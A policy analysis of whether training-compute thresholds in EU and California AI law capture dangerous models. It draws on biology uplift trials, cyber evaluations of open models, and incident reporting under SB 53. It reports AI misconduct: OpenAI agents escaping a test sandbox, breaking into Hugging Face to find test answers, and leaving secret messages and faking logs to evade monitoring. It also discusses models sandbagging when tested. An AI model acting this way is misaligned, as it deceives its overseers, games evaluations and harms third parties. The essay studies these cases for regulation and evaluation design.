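Biological weapons require laboratory work, so the most direct evidence of whether a model helps people make them comes from randomised trials. Researchers randomly assign people to work with or without a model and compare their success rates. The difference is called uplift. These trials are slow and expensive, and their results depend on the users' skill at getting help from the model as well as the model's ability to give it.

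The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a guide to industry practice, describes how developers use such tests to argue that a model is safe enough to release. A developer can compare the new model with an older one that it has already judged safe. It can test whether the model removes a particular obstacle for an attacker, such as a lack of laboratory skill. Or it can simulate most of an attack, with and without the model. The comparison with an older model is the quickest, but if the developer was wrong to judge that model safe, a weaker new model may be dangerous too.

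### Novices in a biology laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public laboratory trial, which ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. Of these, 77 chosen at random could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 could use only the internet.

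Participants worked alone in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The three central tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus, which together resemble the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The assessors didn't know which group each sample came from.

Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed all three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The models seemed to help most with growing cells, where 69% succeeded with them and 55% without, a difference just short of statistical significance. People with models also got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

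Nine completions are too few to show much about whether the models helped. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. By the standard formula, a trial would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate from 6.6%.

The second biology study had a very different result. Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices using models were 4.16 times as accurate as those using only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four problem sets with expert scores, novices with models beat experts without models.

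Both studies used models from mid-2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. These models beat experts on written problems, but the evidence on whether they increase the number of novices who can finish the laboratory work is inconclusive. Whether they count as dangerous therefore depends on which result matters more. The laboratory trial is closer to what an attacker would do, though it left out some necessary steps, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory.

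Neither study compared models above a legal threshold with models below it. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5, one of the models available in the laboratory trial, used about 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, and labels the estimate low-precision. Nesov's revised guess for the Opus 4 models was 7 × 10^25. If these estimates are right, these models fall between the European threshold of 10^25 and the American threshold of 10^26, so the trial provides some evidence about whether the European threshold is too low but very little about the American one. Participants could switch between models, so the researchers couldn't attribute the results to any one of them. A third group limited to models below 10^25 would have shown whether the European threshold separates helpful models from less helpful ones.

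The trials also provide little evidence about specialised biological models. In the laboratory trial, the general models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong reagents. Hong and colleagues point out that newer biology tools such as Biomni Lab make fewer such errors. A model trained only on DNA or protein sequences needs a different trial, because a novice wouldn't know what to ask it. Researchers could give trained biologists a harmless design problem, with and without the model, then check in a laboratory whether the designs work. To judge the revoked federal order's biology threshold, they would have to run this trial with models above and below 10^23 FLOP.

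### Open models and simulated cyberattacks

Cyberattack tests have included open-weight models whose training compute outsiders can estimate. Anyone can download these models' parameters, and some of the developers also publish the amount of training data. The estimates below assume six operations per active parameter per training token. This leaves out part of the computation, but that part was only about 2% of the total for the model described in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

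*GLM-5* (2026), by the Chinese company Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, reports 40 billion active parameters and 28.5 trillion tokens, which gives 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion tokens for the larger model, V4-Pro, which gives 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP. These figures leave out reinforcement learning and other training after pre-training. V4-Pro is probably above the European threshold, because later training would only have to add 3% to its compute. To pass the American threshold, later training would have to use more than nine times as much compute as pre-training.

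The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, a later version of GLM-5. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports results on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older, and V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

AISI also ran each model ten times through a simulated attack called The Last Ones. The attack has 32 steps across a company network of about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5. V4-Pro did well on short tasks, but on this long one it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not a leading model for cyberattacks even when Anthropic released it.

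In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released a stronger open model, Kimi K3. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested it and published the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The two institutes concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone gives it initial access.

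The model's page, *Kimi K3*, lists 104 billion active parameters. If Moonshot used as many tokens as DeepSeek, pre-training took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Reaching the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP in pre-training would have required 160 trillion tokens, almost five times as many. Kimi K3 is probably below the threshold, though a very large amount of reinforcement learning could have put it above.

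Whether Kimi K3 counts as a miss depends on the pass mark. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had built in a path for the attacker. On a harder test, ExploitBench, models had to turn 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser into working attacks. Kimi K3 never managed to run arbitrary code on the target, while the most capable American models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. A law aimed at catastrophes could reasonably set its pass mark at the harder test, and Kimi K3 would then be correctly left out as harmless. If the pass mark were the simulated network, Kimi K3 would be a miss for the 10^26 threshold.

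Even much smaller models can do part of the work of finding software flaws. *HoF-Bench* (2026) describes an experiment in which open models with 3 to 5 billion active parameters reproduced much of the published analysis of flaws that leading models were known for finding. Training such a model takes less than 10^24 FLOP, even on 32 trillion tokens. But the experimenters had already isolated the relevant code, and finding those few lines in a large program may be the hardest part. Different models also did best on different tasks, so a small model's success on one flaw is weak evidence that it would succeed on another.

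### How soon open models catch up

AISI estimates that the open models it tested were 4 to 7 months behind the leading closed ones on cyber tasks, compared with 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts the gap in general performance at 4 to 8 months. DeepSeek estimates that V4-Pro is 3 to 6 months behind in reasoning.

*SoK* (2026), a survey of how well models find and fix software flaws, puts open models' typical delay at about 8 months across twelve security benchmarks, with a range of 5.4 to 10.0. Measured by first documented use on real software, open models took about 10 months to match the first system that could competently find and confirm flaws, and about a year to match the first that could do so at an expert standard. These last two figures are upper limits, because a model may have the ability before anyone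 documents a use.

A short delay before one model catches up with another doesn't by itself show that a compute threshold is wrong, because both models may be below it. GLM-5.2 caught up with Opus 4.6, but Anthropic hasn't published Opus 4.6's training compute. McCandlish says that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP, so Opus 4.6 may, like GLM-5.2, be below the American threshold.

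The delay shows how soon a threshold could stop covering a danger it once covered. If a dangerous skill first appears in a closed model above the line and the usual delay holds, an open model will have it within about a year, perhaps with far less training compute. Nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it. But AISI warns that open models may not match the unusually large jump in cyber capability that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. Three months after that jump, Kimi K3 was still well behind the leading models.

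### A study that could settle more

A better study would start with a list of general-purpose models released within the same few months, with each developer's compute total counted as the statute requires. Testers would choose models at random from several bands of compute, taking most from the bands next to the disputed threshold. Choosing only the best-known open models, as the institutes did, is a good way to find misses, but it gives a poor estimate of how common they are.

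They would also need to put equal effort into elicitation, which means getting each model to perform as well as it can. Equal effort could mean equal tokens or equal spending. AISI gave every model the same limit of 100 million tokens per attempt on the simulated network. At advertised prices, an attempt cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, so an attacker could make 71 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. The study could report results at equal tokens, to compare the models' skill fairly, and at equal spending, to better show what an attacker could do with them.

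The testers would have to publish the pass mark before seeing any results, because otherwise they could choose one that makes the results support either side. Suppose they had said before the laboratory trial that a set of models is dangerous if it at least triples a novice's chance of success on a typical task. The trial's upper estimate of 2.62 would then be fairly good evidence that the mid-2025 models were not dangerous by that standard. If the pass mark had been an increase of one half, the same data would not have settled the question, because the interval runs from well below 1.5 to well above it.

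| Study | Models and training compute | Effort | Pass mark for danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Leading models of mid-2025, some probably between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP | Participants decided how much to use the models | None, though the researchers registered the test of completion in advance |
| Zhang and colleagues | Mostly the same generation | Participants chose among several models | None, but expert scores for comparison |
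| AISI | Two open models near 10^25, and closed models with undisclosed totals | Same token limits, no special elicitation | None |
| UK AISI and CAISI | Kimi K3, probably above 10^25 and below 10^26, and leading American models | Same network test, with the American models' safeguards switched off | None |

The two cyber studies come closest to testing the American threshold, because they gave the same tasks to models that may lie on both sides of it. They could become a real test if developers of the closed models told the institutes their compute totals in confidence, and if the institutes tested many more models, including mediocre ones above 10^26 that nobody now has much reason to examine.

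### Why a pass counts for more than a failure

A model below the threshold that carries out a dangerous task in a sound test has the ability, so the threshold has missed that model. Failure by a model above the threshold is less conclusive, because the model may lack the ability or the testers may have failed to bring it out. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) asks how anyone can judge the release of an open model if evaluations are better at raising concerns than at providing assurance.

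The institutes could have missed Kimi K3's ability to complete the attack in The Last Ones. If its true success rate is one in ten, there was a 35% chance that all ten attempts would fail, and the institutes would then have reported that the model could not complete the attack. This problem is worse for models that are cheap to run, because an attacker can afford more attempts. If a model succeeds on average once in a hundred independent attempts, a tester who makes ten attempts will see no successes 90% of the time, but an attacker who can afford 71 has a 51% chance of at least one success.

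Participants in both biology studies failed to get the most out of the models. In the study of written problems, models working alone often scored higher than novices using them, so the novices were not getting the best available answers. In the laboratory study, 40% of the people with models never gave them a photograph of their work, and participants rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. A determined attacker might use the models better. That possibility matters less if the law is meant to address what ordinary novices would do, since most of them would also use the models badly.

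A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, as Fable 5.2 may have done in Anthropic's audit. The Frontier Model Forum advises testers to check whether a low score reflects a real limit in ability, a refusal to answer, or deliberate underperformance. Deliberate underperformance is the most troubling of these for a threshold, because the models most able to recognise a test and hide an ability are probably among the most capable, and many of those are above the line.

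Negative results also go out of date. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) describes an early study in which GPT-4 exploited most of a set of publicly known flaws and all eight open models exploited none. GPT-4 was the first model above 10^25 FLOP, so at the time this looked like good support for a threshold there. Newer open models have since narrowed the gap. A model can also become more dangerous after testing if someone builds better software for it to work with. Brundage and colleagues warn that audit findings can become misleading within days or weeks.

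A pass can also be misleading. Some participants in the study of written problems found test questions posted in full online, and a model trained on those questions could score well from memory. Testers can also do too much of the work themselves, for example by isolating the faulty code before giving it to the model. They can usually check for both problems by repeating the test with new material and less help. A failure is much harder to confirm, because an elicitation method that nobody has tried might still produce a pass.

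### What would make a failure persuasive

Testers can first show that their test detects the ability. ExploitBench does this, since the leading American models passed many of the tasks that Kimi K3 failed. Without such a comparison, a model's failures may mean only that the test was impossible or the tools were broken.

Testers should try as hard to draw out a model's capabilities as a capable attacker would. For an open model, this includes removing its refusals and training it further on similar tasks, because anyone who downloads it can do the same. Further training also makes deliberate underperformance less likely, though it can't rule it out. AISI did no special elicitation and says it probably underestimated the open models' capabilities slightly.

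Why a model fails also matters. GLM-5.2 stalled at about step 11 of the simulated attack, and AISI couldn't tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or couldn't follow a long plan. Better software might fix the second problem quickly. Testers can distinguish the two by starting the model at each later step in turn. If it fails even when it starts just before the hard step, with a clear description of what to do, that is much better evidence that it lacks the skill.

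The report should state how large an ability the test could have missed. A model that fails all 41 tasks could still have a true success rate of up to about 7% on tasks of that kind, at the usual 95% confidence level. Outsiders also need to see the conditions of the test. Brundage and colleagues note that public information rarely shows exactly how a company ran an evaluation, or whether it softened or withheld an unwelcome finding.

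Showing that a model above the threshold is harmless takes a lot of work if the model is near the frontier, but much less if it is far behind. Suppose a company trains a poor model with 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, and it scores well below an older model on every relevant benchmark. If thorough testing found the older model harmless, there is little reason to run a laboratory trial on the new one. The Frontier Model Forum considers such comparisons usually sufficient for models behind the frontier. False alarms of this kind are therefore fairly easy to prove, unless the model has specialised training that general benchmarks wouldn't detect.

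### Tests instead of a threshold

If tests measure danger and compute is only a rough indicator of it, a law could drop the compute threshold and apply its duties to any model that fails a safety test. Kimi K3 makes this proposal attractive because a test found an ability that the 10^26 threshold would probably have missed. The usual objections are that tests come too late and cost too much.

The objection about cost is weak for automated tests. A government could afford to run all 200 models from the earlier invented example through The Last Ones. Ten attempts per model would cost about $850 in model fees at Opus prices, so the total would be about $170,000, plus staff time and the cost of building the simulation.

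It is much stronger for trials with people. The laboratory trial took about 22,600 hours of participants' time, and testing 200 models with a separate group of 77 novices for each would take 15,400 people. Trials are also slow. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) found that the median randomised trial of a medical language model tested a model that was 21 months old. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every 8 months, it falls about sixfold in 21 months. Researchers can still use a few such trials to find out which cheap tests predict real uplift, and then run those tests on all the other models.

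The better objection is that a duty to protect a model from theft has to start during training, when testers may learn little because later training brings out abilities the unfinished model doesn't show. The Frontier Model Forum describes some early signals, such as how well a partly trained model predicts scientific text, but these are proxies too, and nobody has shown that they track danger better than compute does.

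A law that relied only on tests would also give developers a reason to test badly. A company that put little effort into eliciting a model's dangerous abilities would find fewer of them and so have fewer legal duties. Weak testing would not lower its compute total. Independent testers would solve much of this problem, but the law would still need a rule for which models they must examine, because developers and hobbyists constantly produce modified versions of existing ones. Compute is one of the few figures available for choosing among models before testing them.

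Capability tests are a poor replacement for the compute threshold as a first filter, but they could correct its worst fault. A regulator could keep the threshold and also run cheap automated tests on the most capable models below it, especially those whose parameters are about to be published, because they can't be recalled afterward. The timetable for Kimi K3 suggests this is feasible. Moonshot released the model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its parameters by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment on 23 July. They had time for only a few tests, partly because of how Moonshot was hosting the model, but those were enough to find that it could complete the attack.

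## Incidents involving models outside the law

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, disclosed that an intruder had broken into its systems in an automated attack. Days later, OpenAI said that its models were responsible. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the models were taking an internal test of hacking skill when they escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers. California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but state officials said that the law did not apply to this one.

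People who wanted stricter rules soon cited the case, but it is evidence about the compute threshold only if the threshold is why the law did not apply.

### Why California's law did not apply

SB 53 requires a developer to report an incident only if it involves a model above the 10^26 threshold and is one of four kinds of "critical safety incident".

In AGORA's copy of the statute, three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm. One is a death or injury caused by unauthorised access to a model's parameters, and another is a death or injury caused by the developer losing control of the model. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An unsupervised cyberattack by a model can qualify only on that scale. No account of the Hugging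 Face break-in reports a death, an injury or damage close to $1 billion.

The fourth kind of incident requires no harm. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". That exclusion applies only to the deception category, and only to tests meant to bring out deception, while OpenAI's test was meant to bring out hacking. KQED reported instead that the law covers only incidents that injure people or cause catastrophic harm, and that it excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

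The agents seem to have deceived OpenAI. METR found that they left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The remaining question is whether this showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. Hundreds of agents evading their developer's monitoring while attacking another company could well show that. But they were trying to steal the answers to a test, and OpenAI had deliberately switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks. One can reasonably argue that OpenAI had to report the incident. The state took the opposite view on 10 August, before METR published its findings later that month.

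Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. He was almost certainly referring to the kind of incident, not the compute threshold. A spokesperson for his office later told Mission Local that the legislature did not intend SB 53 to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

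Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan also used the word "thresholds" at the hearing, saying it was "no secret" that none of the frontier companies met the law's thresholds when it passed. Mission Local understood her to mean thresholds of threat. If she meant compute, her remark conflicts with reporting that Grok 3 had passed 10^26 FLOP seven months before Governor Newsom signed the law.

The text of SB 53 gives little support to the suggestion in some coverage that the law did not apply because at least one of the models was unreleased. Developers must publish a transparency report only when they release a model, but the duty to report incidents has no such condition, and the state's reporting form must include a question about whether an incident was associated with internal use. It is less clear whether the law covers a model still in training. The law defines a frontier model as one that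 "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, so a model that has used 6 × 10^25 of a planned 2 × 10^26 may not count yet.

KQED identifies one of the models as GPT-5.6 Sol and another as a more capable model that OpenAI had not released, but it doesn't give the training compute for either. The older GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 were probably below the compute threshold, but OpenAI may have used far more compute for its 2026 models, so they could be above or below it.

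Snow's office would have given the same answer if the legislature had set the threshold at 10^25 operations or covered every model, because the incident would still not have met the law's definition. The Hugging Face case is therefore good evidence that SB 53 defines incidents narrowly, but so far it is not evidence that 10^26 is too high. If OpenAI disclosed that the models were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, the case would show that the threshold also leaves out models that can break into a real company, but not that those models can cause harm on the scale the law was written for.

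The legislature narrowed the definition on purpose. A California Assembly committee analysis lists changes that the bill's supporters accepted to answer their opponents, including dropping independent audits and limiting some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reported that legislators weakened the bill after the technology industry lobbied them.

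### What people asked for afterwards

On 21 August 2026 OpenAI, which had once opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it. The company wanted the law to "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). Under the proposal, as described in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), developers would have to monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and strengthen cybersecurity throughout development. OpenAI would define these incidents as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information.

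That definition covers the Hugging Face break-in, in which the models used stolen credentials. It is broader than the existing one because it doesn't require anyone to be hurt. But it excludes escapes that affect only the developer's own systems, which may be the best warning of an attack on someone else.

OpenAI's request would also keep the law focused on frontier models. If the models that broke into Hugging Face took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, a repeat of the attack would remain exempt under the amended law. Anthropic's models also gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems in 2026, and McCandlish says most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations. If one of those smaller models was involved, Anthropic could show that the threshold missed it by publishing the model's name and compute total.

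State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED in July that he still considered it a strong law. In September he told Mission Local that the Hugging Face incident would have come under SB 1047, his earlier bill, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. That bill would have required yearly outside audits and a means of shutting models down. Wiener said the state could have triggered it in several ways, but the article doesn't identify the provision he had in mind. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI made the more cautious claim that the bill would have given California an earlier start on mandatory audits and on measures to prevent a loss of control.

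Both men were arguing for more duties, which is a separate matter from where to set the compute threshold. Newsom came closer to that question in his veto message, where he objected that SB 1047 focused only on the most expensive and largest models, and so could give the public "a false sense of security". His complaint was that the bill would miss models it should cover. A year later, he signed a law that relies on training compute to select models.

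After the summer's incidents, Newsom ordered state agencies to propose new rules. The preamble to *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026) mentions AI agents that defeated security protocols and people who apparently tried to use AI products to make biological weapons. According to *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (Kuang, 2026), Newsom also asked in the order how to extend incident reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents".

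California's Government Operations Agency developed *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* in consultation with four outside experts and the Office of Emergency Services, and Governor Newsom released it on 18 November. The recommendations appear in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The state would set "baseline standards that all AI companies must follow", and companies would undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment. Developers would have to report more kinds of incident and have verified ways to shut their models down. The state could order an emergency shutdown and limit recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input.

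None of the recommendations specifies an amount of compute, whether 10^26 or a replacement. A standard that literally applied to all AI companies would need no compute threshold. But the announcement also calls for independent oversight of "powerful" models, and officials would need a way to identify them. The proposal could therefore abolish the threshold for basic duties and still need one for more expensive duties such as oversight.

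The incidents that prompted the report are weak evidence for covering every company. The best-known ones came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, which are among the largest developers in the world, so they mainly support closer supervision of large developers, including during internal tests. Evidence that a start-up with a small model needs the same standards has to come from other sources, such as the tests of Kimi K3. The legislature may have to consider this soon, since Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised quick action in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

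### From one incident to a rate

An incident counts as a miss only if the model was below the threshold, the harm was of the kind the law targets, and the model made a real difference to that harm. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes a version of the last condition, since it excludes information that a person could find in much the same form without an AI model, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. If someone tried to make a weapon with a small model that only repeated a textbook, the incident would not count as a miss.

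To show how often a threshold misses, someone has to count the incidents on both sides of the line, estimate how many went unreported, and compare the totals with the number of models and how much people used them. If a known share of incidents gets reported, then

rate per hour of use = reports ÷ (share reported × hours of use).

Suppose a state had these figures for one year, with 12 models above the threshold and 188 below it. An agent-hour is one AI agent working for one hour.

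| | Above the threshold | Below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Models in use | 12 | 188 |
| Agent-hours | 600 million | 300 million |
| Incidents reported | 12 | 3 |
| Reported incidents per 100 million agent-hours | 2 | 1 |
| Share of incidents reported | 90% | 10% |
| Estimated incidents | 13 | 30 |
| Estimated incidents per 100 million agent-hours | 2.2 | 10 |
| Estimated incidents per model | 1.1 | 0.16 |

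Smaller models have half as many reported incidents per hour of use as larger ones, but about four and a half times as many after the correction for unreported incidents. The conclusion depends almost entirely on the share of incidents reported, which is the figure the state is least likely to know. The two rates would be equal if developers of the smaller models had reported 45% of their incidents.

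In the final row of the table, each model above the threshold accounts for about seven times as many incidents as each model below it, because people use the larger models much more. A legislature should consider this figure when deciding which models to regulate, since the law imposes duties model by model. The rate per hour would matter more to a company choosing which model to run. Critics could quote either figure accurately and reach opposite conclusions about whether the smaller models need regulating. Severity also matters, but a simple count gives a defaced website the same weight as a crippled power grid.

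Chance adds more uncertainty because there are only 3 reports. Even if the state knows that one in ten incidents gets reported, the 95% confidence interval for the number of incidents involving models below the threshold runs from about 6 to 88. At the low end of that range, the smaller models would be no riskier per hour than the larger ones.

### Where reports are missing

SB 53 makes the problem worse because it requires developers to report incidents involving frontier models but only encourages them to report incidents involving other foundation models. The official record will therefore be least complete for models below the threshold, which are the ones it could have wrongly excluded. This is another case of verification bias, caused here by missing reports rather than missing examinations. An empty record would also be weak evidence that no incidents had occurred. If one in ten incidents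 below the threshold is reported, there is about a 5% chance that the state would hear of none out of 28.

The gap also affects large companies. Suppose a developer has one model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and another trained with 8 × 10^25, and agents running on the second break into a hospital's network without injuring anyone. Even if the legislature adopted OpenAI's broader definition of an incident, the company would not have to report the break-in, although it is already regulated and has staff who file such reports. California could close this part of the gap without moving the threshold by requiring frontier developers to report incidents involving any of their models. The state would then have comparable records from the same companies for models above and below the threshold.

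Incidents with open models would remain hard to find, because their developers can't see how people use them. Wiener told Mission Local that countless open models are already available and that nobody fully understands how they behave.

Voluntary disclosure doesn't fill the gap, even for the best-known companies. When KQED wrote about the incident in July, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had publicly disclosed that models had escaped containment. Meta did so soon afterwards. KQED rightly warned that the others' silence did not mean they had had no such incidents. The public learned only from a Reuters report months later that OpenAI's agents had also hijacked a German website in May.

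Reports from victims are a useful check because victims can notice an attack whether or not the attacking model was above a legal threshold. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own test. However, victims often can't tell which model was responsible. Hugging Face could see more than 17,000 automated actions, but linking them to particular models required OpenAI's records.

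Comparing two sources can also help estimate how many incidents both have missed. Suppose developers report 10 incidents in a year, victims report 8, and 4 incidents are on both lists. Developers reported half of the incidents that victims reported. If they also reported half of all incidents, there were 20 in total, of which 6 are on neither list. Epidemiologists use this method to estimate how many cases of a disease their registers have missed. It assumes that being on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to be on the other. Large, obvious attacks are likely to be on both, so the method would probably underestimate the total. A regulator could still apply it separately to incidents involving models above and below the threshold, which would be better than assuming the record is complete.

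### When nothing happens above the line

Few incidents among covered models could mean that the models are harmless or that the legal duties are working. Critics of a threshold may cite the low count, but it doesn't show by itself that the law covers too many models. Suppose covered models would cause 20 serious incidents a year without the law, and the tests and safeguards it requires prevent 18 of them. Only 2 would be recorded, and exempting the models because of that low count would let the other 18 happen.

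The obvious comparisons for estimating what the duties prevented are poor. Comparing incidents before and after the law took effect is unreliable because the models changed a great deal over the same period. Comparing states doesn't help much either, because companies offer the same models in all of them. In principle, a regulator could compare models just above the threshold with models just below it, which should be similar apart from their legal duties. However, there are few such models, and developers may have chosen which side of the threshold to be on. The safeguards a company builds for its largest model may also protect its smaller ones.

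Near misses are more informative than completed harm. If a developer's monitoring stopped an agent just before it left a test environment, the model was dangerous and the safeguard worked. If the developer looked hard for such events for a year and found none, the model may well be harmless. Both cases would appear as zero in a record of completed harm. A law that requires developers to report only deaths, injuries and disasters therefore produces little evidence for or against its own threshold. OpenAI's proposed definition would produce more, because it covers conduct that *could* compromise someone's data.

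Covered developers may also discover more incidents because the law makes them monitor their models more closely. Reports could therefore rise after a model becomes subject to the law even if its behaviour has not changed.

### What a useful report would contain

SB 53 requires the state's reporting form to include the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description and whether it was associated with internal use, but not the model's training compute. The office could therefore learn of an incident without learning how far above the threshold the model was, or whether a voluntary report concerned a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations or one trained with 10^22. Anyone who compiles incidents from news coverage will often lack the compute figure too, as in the Hugging Face case.

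To help someone judge a threshold, a report would need to include:

- the exact version of every model involved, and what each one did
- each model's training compute, counted as the law requires, and any larger model it was distilled from
- the tools, the number of agents and any safeguards that were switched off
- the harm that occurred, the harm that nearly occurred, and what stopped it
- who discovered the incident, and how

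If developers object that compute totals are trade secrets, they could report a range instead, such as below 10^25, between 10^25 and 10^26, or above 10^26. The range would be enough to show which incidents a different threshold would have covered, and would reveal little about how a company trains its models. Every developer should also regularly report how many models it has in each range and how much they are used, since developers with no incidents would otherwise never supply these figures.

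The first item on the list matters most when several models take part. OpenAI described the Hugging Face attack as the work of a combination of models, and METR found that about 700 agents joined in. If one model was above 10^26 and another below it, the report would have to show which of them found the flaw that let the agents escape. Investigators could test this by rebuilding the environment and running each model in it alone. If the smaller model succeeded by itself, the threshold missed a model with that ability. If it succeeded only with the larger model's help, the case would be much weaker evidence about small models. Investigators could also run older and smaller models in the same environment to estimate how much training compute the attack required.

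Outsiders could use this information only if the state published some of it. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services will publish only an anonymised summary each year, starting in 2027. That summary could include a count of incidents in each compute range without naming anyone. The first yearly review of the law's definitions is due by 1 January 2027, the day the duty to publish summaries begins, so the reviewers will probably have to work without one. The law does allow the office to share individual reports with other state agencies.

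*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for future policy. The report says California must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and it lists the choice of which companies to cover among the decisions that will shape how the state manages risk for years. The two are connected, because the state learns least about the companies its law leaves out. A state that wants evidence on whether to lower its threshold could require incident reports from developers well below it, while requiring audits and safety frameworks only from those above it.

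## Forecasts of how many models are covered, and what coverage costs

Developers use more compute every year, so a fixed threshold covers more and more models. Critics often treat this growth as a sign that a law covers too many models. Whether it does depends on how many models there will be, how many of them are harmless, and what the law costs the companies that build the harmless ones.

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP released by the end of 2028, with a 90% interval from 103 to 306. For models above 10^26 FLOP, the median is 81, with a 90% interval from 45 to 148.

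### How the forecast works

Kumar and Manning used Epoch AI's database of notable models, which had compute figures for about 450 models. A model counts as notable if, for example, it has more than 1,000 citations, cost more than $1 million to train, or has more than a million monthly users. They fitted their method to the 296 models from 2017 to 2023 and left out 2024 because the entries for that year were probably incomplete.

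They forecast compute first, then worked out how many models it would produce:

1. The compute used for all AI work grows about 4.1-fold a year. This averages a 3.4-fold rate from a forecast by Romeo Dean and the 6.3-fold rate at which training compute in the database had grown. Kumar and Manning gave Dean's figure three times the weight, a choice they call subjective.
2. Training released models takes 40% of that compute in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to running models, research experiments and other uses.
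3. The largest training run of the year takes between roughly 5% and 50% of the training compute, and typically about 16%.
4. Models within a factor of ten of the largest one share about 90% of the training compute, models 10 to 100 times smaller share about 9%, and so on down. This pattern had held fairly steadily since 2017.

Kumar and Manning then filled each size band with simulated models of random size until the band's compute ran out. They repeated this 1,000 times with different growth rates and shares to get the intervals.

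| Median forecast (90% interval) | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total above 10^25 FLOP at year's end | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| Total above 10^26 FLOP at year's end | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| Total above 10^27 FLOP at year's end | 0 (0–0) | 2 (0–5) | 10 (1–20) | 27 (9–56) |
| New models that year within a factor of ten of the largest | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 16 (7–31) | 15 (7–35) |

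Based on the median forecasts, developers will release about 22 new models above 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and 48 in 2028. The cumulative total rises by more models each year, but its annual growth rate falls from 71% in 2026 to 41% in 2028.

### How far to trust it

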